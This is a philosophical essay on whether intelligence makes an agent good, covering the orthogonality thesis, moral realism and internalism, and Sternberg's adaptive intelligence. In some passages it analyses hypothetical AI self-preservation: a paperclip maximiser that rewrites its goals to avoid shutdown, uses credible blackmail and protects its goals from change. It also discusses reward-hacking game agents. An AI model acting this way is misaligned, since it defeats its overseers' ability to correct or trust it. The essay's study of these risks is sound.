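The most familiar of the three is that behaving well can serve one's own interests. Like Kant's shopkeeper, people often treat others well because they expect something in return or want a good reputation. JoshuaFox's wiki article *Benevolence* explains that this gives an AI a reason to help humans only while the two are roughly equal in power. Humans would have little to offer a much more intelligent machine, or to threaten it with. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), by Lincoln Cannon, a writer on technology and religion, describes a talk in which Fox illustrated this limit with the way humans treat horses. Cannon answers that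 Fox overlooks the growing influence of the animal rights movement. His point about people is fair, but horses can't repay or punish anyone, so the movement is better evidence that some people value animals for their own sake.

A lasting benevolent disposition would be more dependable than a calculation about rewards. It can also benefit the agent, since people cooperate more readily with someone they believe to be truly altruistic, but this requires that others can see the agent's real motives. And if engineers gave the machine this disposition, it is benevolent because of their work and not because it is intelligent.

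The remaining possibility is that the machine comes to value human welfare for its own sake. JoshuaFox notes that humans sometimes go through a moral shift, described by Kant, in which they learn to value benevolence as more than a means to an end. A powerful AI is less likely to do so, because changing its goals would usually make it less likely to achieve the ones it has. For example, a machine that aims only to make paperclips would judge a switch to making thumbtacks by its current goal, and the switch would normally result in fewer paperclips.

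Cannon objects that people, and even existing computer programs, have competing goals that change their behaviour from one context to another. He doubts that an inflexible mind would count as superintelligent. People do seem to change their final goals, though Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises on reflection. That seems a little doubtful, since people have starved themselves for a cause. Competing goals make change possible, but they don't ensure that the change is towards kindness. Even so, Cannon agrees with Fox's practical conclusion that engineers should build in benevolence rather than wait for it to appear.

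The argument about keeping one's goals would also apply to a machine that was benevolent from the start. It would have the same reason to protect its benevolence as the other machine has to protect its interest in paperclips.

### Reward and skill in machine learning

Armstrong's machines are mostly imaginary, but Dung argues, more tentatively, from the way engineers already build AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Engineers write the reward function, which determines how much reward each outcome earns, and they can change it without changing the learning method. Dung says that for more or less any reward function, training can produce a system that excels at maximising it. If the reward function fixes the system's goal, and the system's skill at getting reward is its intelligence, then its goal and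 its intelligence are independent in practice as well as in theory.

Mistakes in reward functions illustrate how a system can be very good at something no one wanted. Systems that play video games often find an exploit that earns points without playing the game properly. One such system goes round in circles indefinitely, collecting rewards. Its skill did not lead it to abandon a pointless activity.

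Dung acknowledges that not every reward function works, because training can fail if rewards are too rare. It is also an open question whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks from just any reward function. If such broad ability required particular rewards, intelligence would constrain which goals a system could have. For systems trained in other ways, such as by imitating examples, it is less clear what their final goals would be, or whether they have any.

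The argument also depends on treating the reward function as the system's goal. Dung counts a system as having a goal if it shows a certain pattern of behaviour. Someone who thinks goals require more may deny that the game-playing system has any. The system would still be skilled without being benevolent, which is enough for the claim that an intelligent system need not be good.

### Exceptions to the thesis

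Bostrom and Armstrong both accept that some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or can't last. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. Armstrong gives the example of a highly intelligent agent that could never act sensibly on its goal because it needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is.

Goals about one's own intelligence are another exception. An agent that urgently wants to be stupid might start out brilliant but wouldn't stay brilliant for long. Neither exception does much to support the hope that intelligence brings goodness, since many harmful goals are simple and have nothing to do with the agent's intelligence.

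Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a more interesting case in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. An agent normally has reason to keep its goals, but it may do better by changing them if other agents can see the change and treat it differently. In their story, a machine that cares only about paperclips realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe it. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later makes its code easier to read so that they can check.

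Even a machine that doesn't care about people could have reason to change its goal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with its original goal it has a 10% chance of staying switched on and would then make 1,000 paperclips, while with a new goal it has a 90% chance and would make 600. Changing its goal raises its expected output from $0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 100$ paperclips to $0.9 \times 600 = 540$, so the change is better even when judged by the original goal.

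Because a more intelligent machine is more likely to see such opportunities, its goals would depend partly on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the thesis. Let $C(i, g, e)$ mean that intelligence level $i$ and final goal $g$ can go together in environment $e$. Leaving aside the exceptions already mentioned, the versions are:

$$\text{strong: } \forall e\, \forall i\, \forall g\; C(i,g,e) \qquad\qquad \text{weak: } \forall i\, \forall g\, \exists e\; C(i,g,e)$$

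The strong version of the thesis is that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible in every environment, while the weak version is that each pairing is possible in at least one. Their examples count against only the strong version. They accept the thesis in full for a machine that is by far the most powerful agent around, because it needn't worry about what others think of its goals. A machine with a few powerful neighbours would probably adjust its goals somewhat. If many equal machines competed fiercely for the resources they need to survive, each might give up almost everything it originally cared about, and the survivors could end up with nearly the same goals.

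Those shared goals need not be kind. A machine might make itself trustworthy to its allies, but it might also give itself a goal that made its blackmail threats believable. Or, in a negotiation over how to split $100, it might become so averse to getting less than $80 that the other side gives in. It would be adapting to whoever had the power to help or hurt it. None of this refutes the weak version, which is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee benevolence.

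### The objection from evolved values

Dung remarks that to undermine the thesis, a critic must show that some abilities require particular goals. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, attempts something close to this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that living things developed knowledge and values together because both helped them survive. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is both predicting that the berry will make it ill and judging it bad to eat. He thinks a mind uses values to pick out which of the countless facts around it are worth attending to.

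Without such a filter, Heylighen says, a mind would have too much to consider. A chess player with about 30 possible moves in each of 60 turns faces $30^{60}$ sequences, or roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000}$ forms. No computer could check them all against a single goal. AI researchers call the difficulty of finding what is relevant the frame problem. Heylighen believes that large language models avoid it by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and that they absorb human values in the process. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest using people as raw material, because little in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

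This is a serious difficulty for AIXI, which no computer can run for much the same reason. Practical machines are less affected, because instrumental intelligence doesn't require checking every possibility. Chess programs beat people without examining all $4 \times 10^{88}$ sequences. They do need to recognise promising moves, so Heylighen is right that intelligence needs something like values in his broad sense of systematic preferences. But preferences that pick out what is relevant can serve a bad goal as well as a good one. A chess program's preferences are about winning, and a poisoner also needs a good sense of what is relevant.

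Defenders of the thesis can also use Heylighen's own account of evolution. He says natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces wars and struggles for power to an evolved instinct for dominance. So even if intelligence and values evolved together, those values included the ones held by Roman emperors who murdered their rivals.

Language models are a harder case because, Heylighen thinks, they learned mostly from writing that condemns such things. But he also says their goals come from their users, and he wants developers to train them to refuse requests from terrorists and criminals. If absorbing human values were enough to make a model good, it wouldn't need that further training. A machine that works towards whatever goal its user supplies is also close to what Bostrom had in mind, although the goal belongs to the user.

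Heylighen's argument is more convincing as a prediction about machines that learn from human writing. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. If Heylighen is right about how language models learn, developers who train models on human text get something resembling those values without having to write them down.

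### From possible to likely

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine any goal they liked, even if they knew how to make it intelligent. It also does not make the machine's behaviour unpredictable. Competent designers can expect the machine to pursue the goal they gave it, and a machine copied from a human brain may inherit that person's motives. Nearly any goal gives a machine some reason to keep operating, since it can usually achieve more if it still exists.

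People sometimes treat the thesis as settling more than this. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), for example, argues that intelligence is not the same as wisdom, because otherwise the thesis would be false. But a reader who thinks enough intelligence brings wisdom will reject the thesis. The paper also notes that faults such as flattering users have persisted in language models as they became more capable. This evidence is more useful because it doesn't assume the answer.

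According to Cannon, Fox argued that the atoms of the universe could be arranged in a vast number of ways and that humanity could survive in only a narrow set of them, so most complex goals are probably incompatible with human welfare. This would be alarming if engineers picked goals at random. If only one possible goal in a billion were benevolent, a random choice would almost certainly produce a machine that isn't benevolent, but engineers who aimed at benevolence might still achieve it 95% of the time. The probability depends on how people build the machine, which we can't learn by counting possible goals.

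Armstrong makes a similar point about his own thesis. A particular team will build the first human-level AIs by particular methods, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals, so the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals. He adds that designers may fail to give the machine the goal they specified, or may succeed and then discover that they specified the wrong one. Fox's counting argument is stronger in those cases, because nobody deliberately chose the goal the machine ends up with. How much stronger depends on how far that goal is from what the designers wanted, and a machine that absorbed ordinary human values from its training might not end up far from it.

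## The case that enough knowledge would make an agent good

The dictionary definition does not exclude moral knowledge. If people can know that cruelty is wrong, much as they know that the Earth is round, then a capacity to acquire knowledge includes a capacity to acquire moral knowledge. If learning that cruelty is wrong also changed how an agent behaved, intelligence would bring goodness. For example, a machine that at first cared only about paperclips might learn enough to abandon that goal.

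But a capacity can go unused, and a machine that spends all its time on chess may know no ethics. So even if moral knowledge makes people good, a being can be intelligent in the dictionary sense and not be good yet. Philosophers who connect knowledge with goodness therefore tend to discuss agents that already know a great deal. In the debate about AI, that usually means a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, presumably including ethics.

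### Socrates on doing wrong knowingly

In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates suggests that someone who has learned what is good and bad will never act against that knowledge. He says most people disagree, because they think a man can know what is best and still do something else when anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear overpowers his knowledge. Protagoras, a famous paid teacher, agrees with Socrates and adds that it would be a disgrace for him of all people to deny the power of knowledge.

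They then have to explain a common experience. People say they knew they shouldn't have another drink, but pleasure overcame them. Socrates argues that this description makes no sense:

1. People call some pleasures bad only because they lead to disease, poverty and other pains later. They call surgery and military training good, although these hurt, because they lead to health and safety. So people really measure good and bad by pleasure and pain over the long run.
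2. If "pleasant" and "good" are two names for one thing, either word can replace the other. The man who does evil because pleasure overcomes him then does evil because the good overcomes him, which is ridiculous.
3. The most it could mean is that he accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good. Nobody who saw their true sizes would do that.
4. So he must have misjudged the sizes. Objects look bigger close up, and so do pleasures.

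Suppose another bottle of wine would bring a drinker 10 units of pleasure tonight and 30 units of pain tomorrow, but the pain looks like only 8 units because it is further away. He will open the bottle if he goes by appearances, but not if he has learned to correct for distance, as people do when they judge the height of a faraway tower. Socrates calls this skill an art of measurement. Plato has him conclude that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree" and that no one willingly goes after what he thinks is evil.

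On this view, the clever criminal is ignorant. He may know all about locks and alarms, but he has misjudged what is worth having. We can still call him intelligent, because he could have learned what he doesn't know. He therefore needs teaching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, Socrates draws this conclusion in the *Apology*, saying that the proper response to wrongdoing is education rather than retribution.

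The argument about wine deals only with the drinker's own pleasures and pains. A thief who steals an old woman's savings and enjoys them for thirty years may have measured correctly, since most of the pain is hers. To show that a knowledgeable person would not rob her, Socrates has to add that doing wrong harms the wrongdoer. He believes this, and in the *Crito* he holds that wrong actions damage the soul, which matters more than the body, so the thief has lost more than he gained. But Glaucon's story of the invisible shepherd was meant to cast doubt on this claim, and the art of measurement does not support it.

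Scholars also dispute whether Socrates accepted his own conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he may have been showing Protagoras the odd results that follow from the idea that virtue is teachable. The doctrine also presupposes a very strict standard for knowledge. Socrates denies only that passion leads people who have the relevant knowledge to do wrong. This makes the doctrine hard to test, because its defenders can say that any wrongdoer lacked that knowledge.

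Liu (2022), in *Ignorance in Plato's Protagoras*, argues that ignorance in the dialogue is a flaw in the structure of the soul, in which inferior elements dominate the ones that ought to rule, rather than a lack of knowledge. If that is right, more information would not reform the clever criminal, because the fault lies in what governs him. Socrates' view would then give little support to the expectation that a machine will become good simply by learning more.

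### The argument from moral truth

The modern argument doesn't rely on pleasure or on harm to the soul. Dung sets out a version that he takes from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. It has three premises:

- Moral realism: there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
- Knowability: these truths are within reach of intelligence, so a superintelligence would know them.
- Moral internalism: anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it.

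Moral realism and internalism together imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right. Suppose a machine could make more paperclips by melting down a town's water pipes. If realism is correct, it may be a fact that this would be wrong. A superintelligence would discover that fact, and if internalism is also correct, the discovery would give it a motive to leave the pipes alone.

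The argument needs all three premises. If there are no moral truths, the machine has nothing to discover, and if moral truths can't be known, intelligence won't help it discover them. If internalism is false, the machine could know that melting the pipes is wrong and not care. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) calls the combination of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Häggström is sceptical of it, and remarks on how benign the universe would be if its laws guaranteed that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would strive against what is bad.

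Philosophers are divided about the premises. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a survey they ran online in October and November 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers they invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. Dung gives the results for specialists in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what morality is and whether there are moral truths. The table shows the percentage of these specialists who accept or lean towards each view.

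| View | All respondents | Metaethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1% | 25.9% |
| Moral internalism | 41.0% | 41.2% |
| Moral externalism | 39.3% | 44.8% |

Externalists think that a person can judge an act to be right and feel no pull towards doing it. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, the survey's own page on that question, shows that another 11.7% of respondents were undecided and 6.3% thought the question too unclear to answer. Opinion has also moved. In departments comparable to those in a 2009 survey, support for internalism fell from 34.9% to 29.6%, while support for externalism rose from 29.8% to 33.2%. (These figures are lower because they count people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue.)

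The relevant number for the argument is how many people accept both realism and internalism. Among metaethicists, it must be roughly between $65.4 + 41.2 - 100 \approx 7\%$ and 41%. If the two views were unrelated, it would be about $0.654 \times 0.412 \approx 27\%$. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower than that. Dung's view makes sense, because if moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, it is easier to see how someone could know them and remain unmoved.

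The figures show that the argument combines a popular premise with a much more contested one, but they don't show which views are correct. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on the truth, and they don't offer their results as a guide to it.

Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument requires. Some say that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, but a machine might not meet that condition. Others say that a moral judgment always provides some motivation, but that stronger desires can override it. A machine might then be slightly reluctant to melt the pipes but do it anyway.

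*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online essay, makes the more modest case that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, so if there are moral truths, they should tend to have more true moral beliefs, and these tend to affect their goals. The essay concedes in a footnote that this argument doesn't rule out a superintelligent paperclip maker among all the possible designs.

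One commenter replied that these are all tendencies of unknown strength, and that a series of them doesn't add up to "likely". Some invented numbers show why. Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with true moral beliefs, and true moral beliefs have a correlation of 0.5 with good goals. If intelligence affects goals only by way of moral beliefs, then in a simple linear model its correlation with good goals is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Differences in intelligence would account for about 6% of the variation in goals. If intelligence also affects goals in other ways, the two correlations of 0.5 guarantee even less:

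$$r_{\text{intelligence, goals}} \ge 0.5 \times 0.5 - \sqrt{(1-0.5^2)(1-0.5^2)} = 0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5.$$

More intelligent agents could then have worse goals on average, even though both links in the chain were positive.

Even a machine that did what is objectively right might not be good for us. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom considers that morality might require maximising pleasure. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement for that. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests letting people keep the Milky Way while the machine converts everything else. Such an outcome might be morally excellent, but it is not what most people mean when they hope that superintelligence will be good.

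### The amoralist

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but is completely indifferent to them. Such a person might write fine papers on ethics and give friends good moral advice without feeling any inclination to follow it. Externalists treat the amoralist as a counterexample to internalism.

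Internalists usually answer that the amoralist doesn't make real moral judgments. R. M. Hare thought people can use "ought" in an "inverted commas" sense, much as a non-religious scholar of Jewish dietary law can say which foods are forbidden without feeling any obligation to avoid them. Other internalists say the amoralist doesn't fully grasp what moral words mean.

Dung points out that both answers allow for brilliant moral theorists who don't care about morality. Internalists deny only that such people sincerely judge anything to be wrong. Their view is about what counts as a moral judgment, so it doesn't predict how an intelligent agent will behave. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

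The gap is easier to see in symbols. Let $S$ mean that an agent is superintelligent, $T$ that it can work out the right answers to moral questions, $J$ that it sincerely judges acts to be right or wrong, and $M$ that those judgments move it to act. The argument from moral truth supplies

$$S \to T \quad \text{and} \quad J \to M.$$

To get from $S$ to $M$, the argument also needs $T \to J$. But internalists reject $T \to J$ when they say that an amoralist can have all the right answers without making moral judgments.

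A realist might defend the missing step by claiming that nobody can really work out the right answers without being moved by them. Perhaps a being that had never minded pain couldn't understand what is wrong with torture. But a colour-blind person can learn that ripe tomatoes are red, and a machine could similarly learn to predict what the wisest moral thinkers would say about any case. If moral understanding takes more than this, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack it, so instrumental intelligence would not guarantee moral understanding, let alone good conduct.

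### Two senses of "intelligence"

Many people feel that a machine willing to destroy the world for paperclips would have to be stupid in some way. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, develop this thought into an objection. They are responding to the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction, which they reconstruct as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
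2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The machine in the first premise would escape our control because it had much more of the broad, general intelligence that humans have. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they think is true only of instrumental intelligence. If so, the two premises cannot be combined into a valid argument.

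They support this with the example of chess. A chess program can play far better than any human and be completely harmless, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off. But people who can reason about things outside a game also ask what the game is for. An adult may let a child win so that both enjoy themselves, or stop playing because something more important has come up.

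Müller and Cannon then imagine a superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. If the program can work out what is relevant to winning, they see no reason why it wouldn't also ask whether winning is worth it.

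Someone who disagrees could say that the program couldn't reflect on its goals, that it could but wouldn't, that it would never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the result. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. They also consider a machine that has moral insight but no moral motivation, and think that anyone who assumes such a machine is possible needs to argue for it.

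Dung answers that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give a machine a motive to change it. Its current goal will normally give it a reason not to change the goal, as it did for the machine that preferred paperclips to thumbtacks.

Häggström goes through the four possibilities and reaches a similar conclusion. A superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, or it wouldn't be one. It must also act on whatever goals it ends up with, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean what a system acts to achieve. How often it would reflect is an open question. People seem to reflect on their goals more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would reflect more than people, although he admits this is wild extrapolation. But it would rarely or never switch goals, apart from unusual bargains with other agents, because it would judge any new goal by its current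 one.

He also answers the point about the Go program by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a program. The program may be able to consider the thought or, in a stronger sense, to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that we can. But greater intelligence makes some conclusions less accessible, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligent agents avoid false beliefs. Whether the program would conclude that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim may be false. If it means "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "lowers the world's balance of pleasure over suffering", the program can agree that killing everyone is bad without changing its behavior, because its only goal is to win at Go.

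This reply works unless "bad" has an objective meaning that would also move the program, which brings back the Tall Order. Häggström concedes this. He recalls that the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't broaden its view and see that protecting ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so never had paperclips as its final goal; its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which is what the critic doubts.

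Häggström concludes that the possibility of the Tall Order lowers the risk from AI but does not remove it. Let $t$ be the probability that the Tall Order holds, and $r$ the risk of catastrophe if it doesn't. Even if a moral superintelligence would never harm us, the overall risk is $(1-t)\,r$. With invented values of 30% for $t$ and 10% for $r$, that comes to 7%.

Müller and Cannon don't claim that intelligent machines must be good, either. They agree that a machine with great instrumental intelligence could pursue any goal, and they warn that it could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They disagree with Häggström about machines that can think about anything at all.

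### Learning facts and learning values

Dung's reply assumes that a machine can come to understand morality without caring about it. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suggests that the two may be harder to separate. An agent has to become sensitive to features that bear on what is true, such as whether a witness is reliable, in order to learn about the world, and to features that bear on what is right, such as whether someone is in pain, in order to behave well. Railton hypothesizes that these sensitivities have a common source, so that neither develops fully without the other. If so, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral responsiveness without damaging its ability to solve problems.

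If Railton is right, an immoral superintelligence would be unlikely to come about by default, and much of the worry about AI would be unfounded. He doesn't say that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones.

How well Dung's reply works here depends on what "responsive" means. A con artist is responsive to other people's distress in the sense that he notices at once who is lonely and what would reassure them, but he has no wish to help. If general intelligence requires only this kind of noticing, Railton's hypothesis doesn't support any conclusion about benevolence. If it requires being moved by what one notices, some abilities depend on particular goals, which is what Dung says a critic of the orthogonality thesis has to show.

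Evidence about people would not settle whether enough knowledge would make a machine good. Children learn much of what they know from people they love and depend on, so their knowledge and concern for others may grow together. A machine that learns from stored text has no such relationship with the people who wrote it.

Dung also reports an argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, while large parts of the German population did. This might suggest that intellectual ability helped people to see that Nazism was evil. Dung names the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. But many of the scientists who emigrated were Jewish, and a person doesn't need unusual insight to object to a government that has dismissed and threatened him. A handful of famous physicists is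 also not a representative sample of intelligent people.

### Petersen on goals that a machine must learn

Dung and Häggström both imagine a machine with a definite final goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that engineers could give a machine a definite goal of any complexity. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap at once. It also leaves open whether something still counts as a paperclip when nobody can ever use it, because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips. If only useful paperclips count, the machine is much less threatening. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

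Petersen argues that a machine could learn its final goal by using coherence as the standard for correcting it. He is answering a problem he calls "Hume's dilemma". If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Coherence avoids the problem, he thinks, because it is too formal to count as a goal itself. For example, someone who wants "a good holiday" works out what that means by going back and forth between places, prices and memories of past trips until everything fits together. None of these settles the question alone, and she ends up with a much more specific goal than she started with.

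Petersen then argues that coherence would lead a machine towards ethics. He begins with the philosopher Sharon Street's variation on Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Street's character, Hortense, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent, by contrast, has to be able to count on its future self to cooperate.

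A program can copy itself or split in two, so there may be no fact about which later program is that future self. Petersen thinks a superintelligence would therefore treat all its successors as partners in a single project. He thinks the project also includes its human designers, so the machine would try to find out what they wanted paperclips for. A designer might have wanted them for revenge. But Petersen sees no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's, so the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, and he thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

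The last steps of Petersen's argument are the hardest to accept. Two things can be different without a sharp line between them, as day and night are. A woman can learn exactly what her great-grandparents hoped their descendants would do and feel no obligation to do it. An agent with coherent aims also need not be kind. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. Petersen hopes a superintelligence would differ from Caligula because of what it would believe about copies and successors, but Caligula could believe all of that too.

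Petersen also admits that his argument doesn't apply to goals simple enough to program directly. If engineers could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, and this was enough to drive a superintelligence, he writes, we would "still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. A chain of six claims, each 82% likely given the ones before it, has about the same chance of being true, since $0.82^6 \approx 0.30$. Engineers might still succeed in making a superintelligence good on purpose, so the other 70% is not the chance that it would be bad.

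Even if the path to ethics fails, Petersen's starting point creates a difficulty for Dung and Häggström. A machine can reject every alternative to its goal only if it already knows what its goal is. While it is still working out its goal, it has no fixed standard for judging the alternatives.

### People who change their goals

People seem to spend much of their lives in that position. According to Müller and Cannon, a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and revise it. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value warm company more than money. Such cases are the best answer to the argument that an agent never has a motive to change its final goal. The argument isn't specific to machines, so if it were sound it should apply to people too, and people do appear to change their final goals.

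One could object that Scrooge wanted happiness all along and merely discovered a better way to get it. Petersen replies that "happiness" is too vague to guide anyone, so there is no clear difference between working out what it consists of and acquiring a new goal. Häggström's answer to Lindenfors has the same weakness. If we redescribe every change of heart as the discovery of a better means, it becomes true by definition that nobody revises a final goal, but we can't use that definition to predict whether a particular miser or machine will be the same in ten years.

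Dung and Häggström also offer reasons why people and machines might differ. Dung suggests that training may fix an AI system's goals by a process independent of its reasoning, which may not be true of people. Häggström regards human flexibility as a symptom of confusion. In his view, people have no clear view of their final goals, if they have any, so they try one after another and are easily influenced by others. He considers the nearest human equivalent to a paperclip maximiser to be a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose, because the addict knows what he wants.

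Häggström may be right about a machine with an explicit goal, but an intelligent machine won't necessarily have one. A machine with many loosely formed aims might reconsider them as people do, which could make it better or worse. Scrooge became kinder, but reflection also leads some people to cruelty. Kaczynski's journals, for example, suggest that he had thought about his life at great length.

Häggström credits Armstrong with a way to picture the disagreement, in which every possible goal is a point in a space and an agent moves through the space as it reflects on its goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the agent could come to rest almost anywhere. If the Tall Order holds, it can come to rest only at the goal prescribed by the true morality. There could also be an intermediate number of resting places, in which case designers would need to start the agent near a good one.

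The hope that all intelligent agents would end up with a good goal depends on the premise that no mind can fully understand that an act is wrong without being moved to avoid it. The opposing case depends on the premise that some mind could understand everything we know about right and wrong and still judge it by a goal it got from elsewhere.

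## The case for including good ends in the definition

The philosophers who think that knowledge makes people good mostly keep the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" and argue about what it leads to. The psychologist Robert Sternberg wants to change the meaning. He thinks the usual idea of intelligence is too narrow, because under it people can count as highly intelligent while ruining the world they live in. If he is right, the argument from clever criminals fails because it starts from the wrong definition.

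### From getting what you want to the common good

Sternberg earlier described successful intelligence as skill in getting whatever one wants, so a thief could have plenty of it. By 2018 this bothered him. In *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems*, he writes that intelligence has a dark side, because Nelson Mandela used his for good ends but Hitler and Stalin used theirs for bad ones.

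Sternberg's first remedy was to add wisdom to the analytical, creative and practical skills that made up successful intelligence. *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) explains why this only partly worked. Someone who invents a weapon that could destroy civilisation, makes sure that it works and arranges flawless delivery might score 10 out of 10 for each of the three skills and 0 for wisdom. Their average would be 7.5, which is higher than that of a decent person who scores 7 for everything. We could avoid this by making wisdom a necessary condition, for example by using each person's lowest score instead of the average. The weapon maker would then get 0 and the decent person 7.

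Sternberg instead proposed a separate concept, adaptive intelligence. He holds that almost all definitions of intelligence involve adapting to one's environment, and he uses "adaptation" in its biological sense, which concerns the survival of a species or its genes. His concept also includes changing one's environment and finding a new one, since otherwise cockroaches, which have lasted about 300 million years, would seem very intelligent. By this standard, people who overheat the planet or overuse antibiotics until the drugs stop working are behaving unintelligently, even if they score well on IQ tests.

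Sternberg, Chowkase and colleagues (2022) make the moral part explicit in a later paper, *Criterion-Referenced Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment*. They say that adaptive intelligence aims at a common good and requires people to balance the interests of everyone affected, over the short and long term, in light of ethical values. By this definition, someone can be very good at getting what they want and still lack adaptive intelligence.

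Sternberg (2024) defines "dark intelligence" as creative, analytical and practical abilities and attitudes that people can and do use for "negative, harmful, and, sometimes, malign purposes". The definition refers to particular tasks and situations, which fits the view in *Adaptive Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2021) that intelligence is an interaction between a person, a task and a situation rather than a fixed trait. A chemist might use the same abilities to treat patients at work and to poison a rival at home.

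Sternberg calls dark intelligence extremely common. Since dark intelligence is still intelligence, the concept supports the conclusion that intelligent people need not be good. He can consistently say that adaptive and dark intelligence are two uses of the same abilities, but then good ends are part of the meaning of "adaptive", not of "intelligence". In 2022, however, he and his colleagues considered calling their concept "adaptive competence" but decided against it because they thought it was "very much intelligence".

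### Reasons to change the definition

Sternberg's most basic argument is that intelligence must have a purpose. In *How Mighty Are the Mitochondria in Causing Individual Differences in Intelligence?* (2020), he asks, "If slow-motion self-destruction is intelligent, what is stupid?"

The question has some force because people can each make a clever choice and still do badly together. Suppose 100 firms share a river. Each firm that dumps its waste saves 10 but does 20 of damage, spread equally over all 100 firms. A firm is then $10 - 20/100 = 9.8$ better off if it dumps, whatever the others do. But if they all dump, each one saves 10 and suffers 20, so it is 10 worse off than if nobody had dumped. If we judge each manager separately, all 100 decisions look good, even though together they kill the river.

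One could reply that the managers are greedy or that they need a law against dumping, and that neither greed nor the absence of a law is a lack of intelligence. Sternberg answers the point about greed by saying that adaptive intelligence "by definition" requires behaviour that helps the species or its genes survive. This answer won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the definition.

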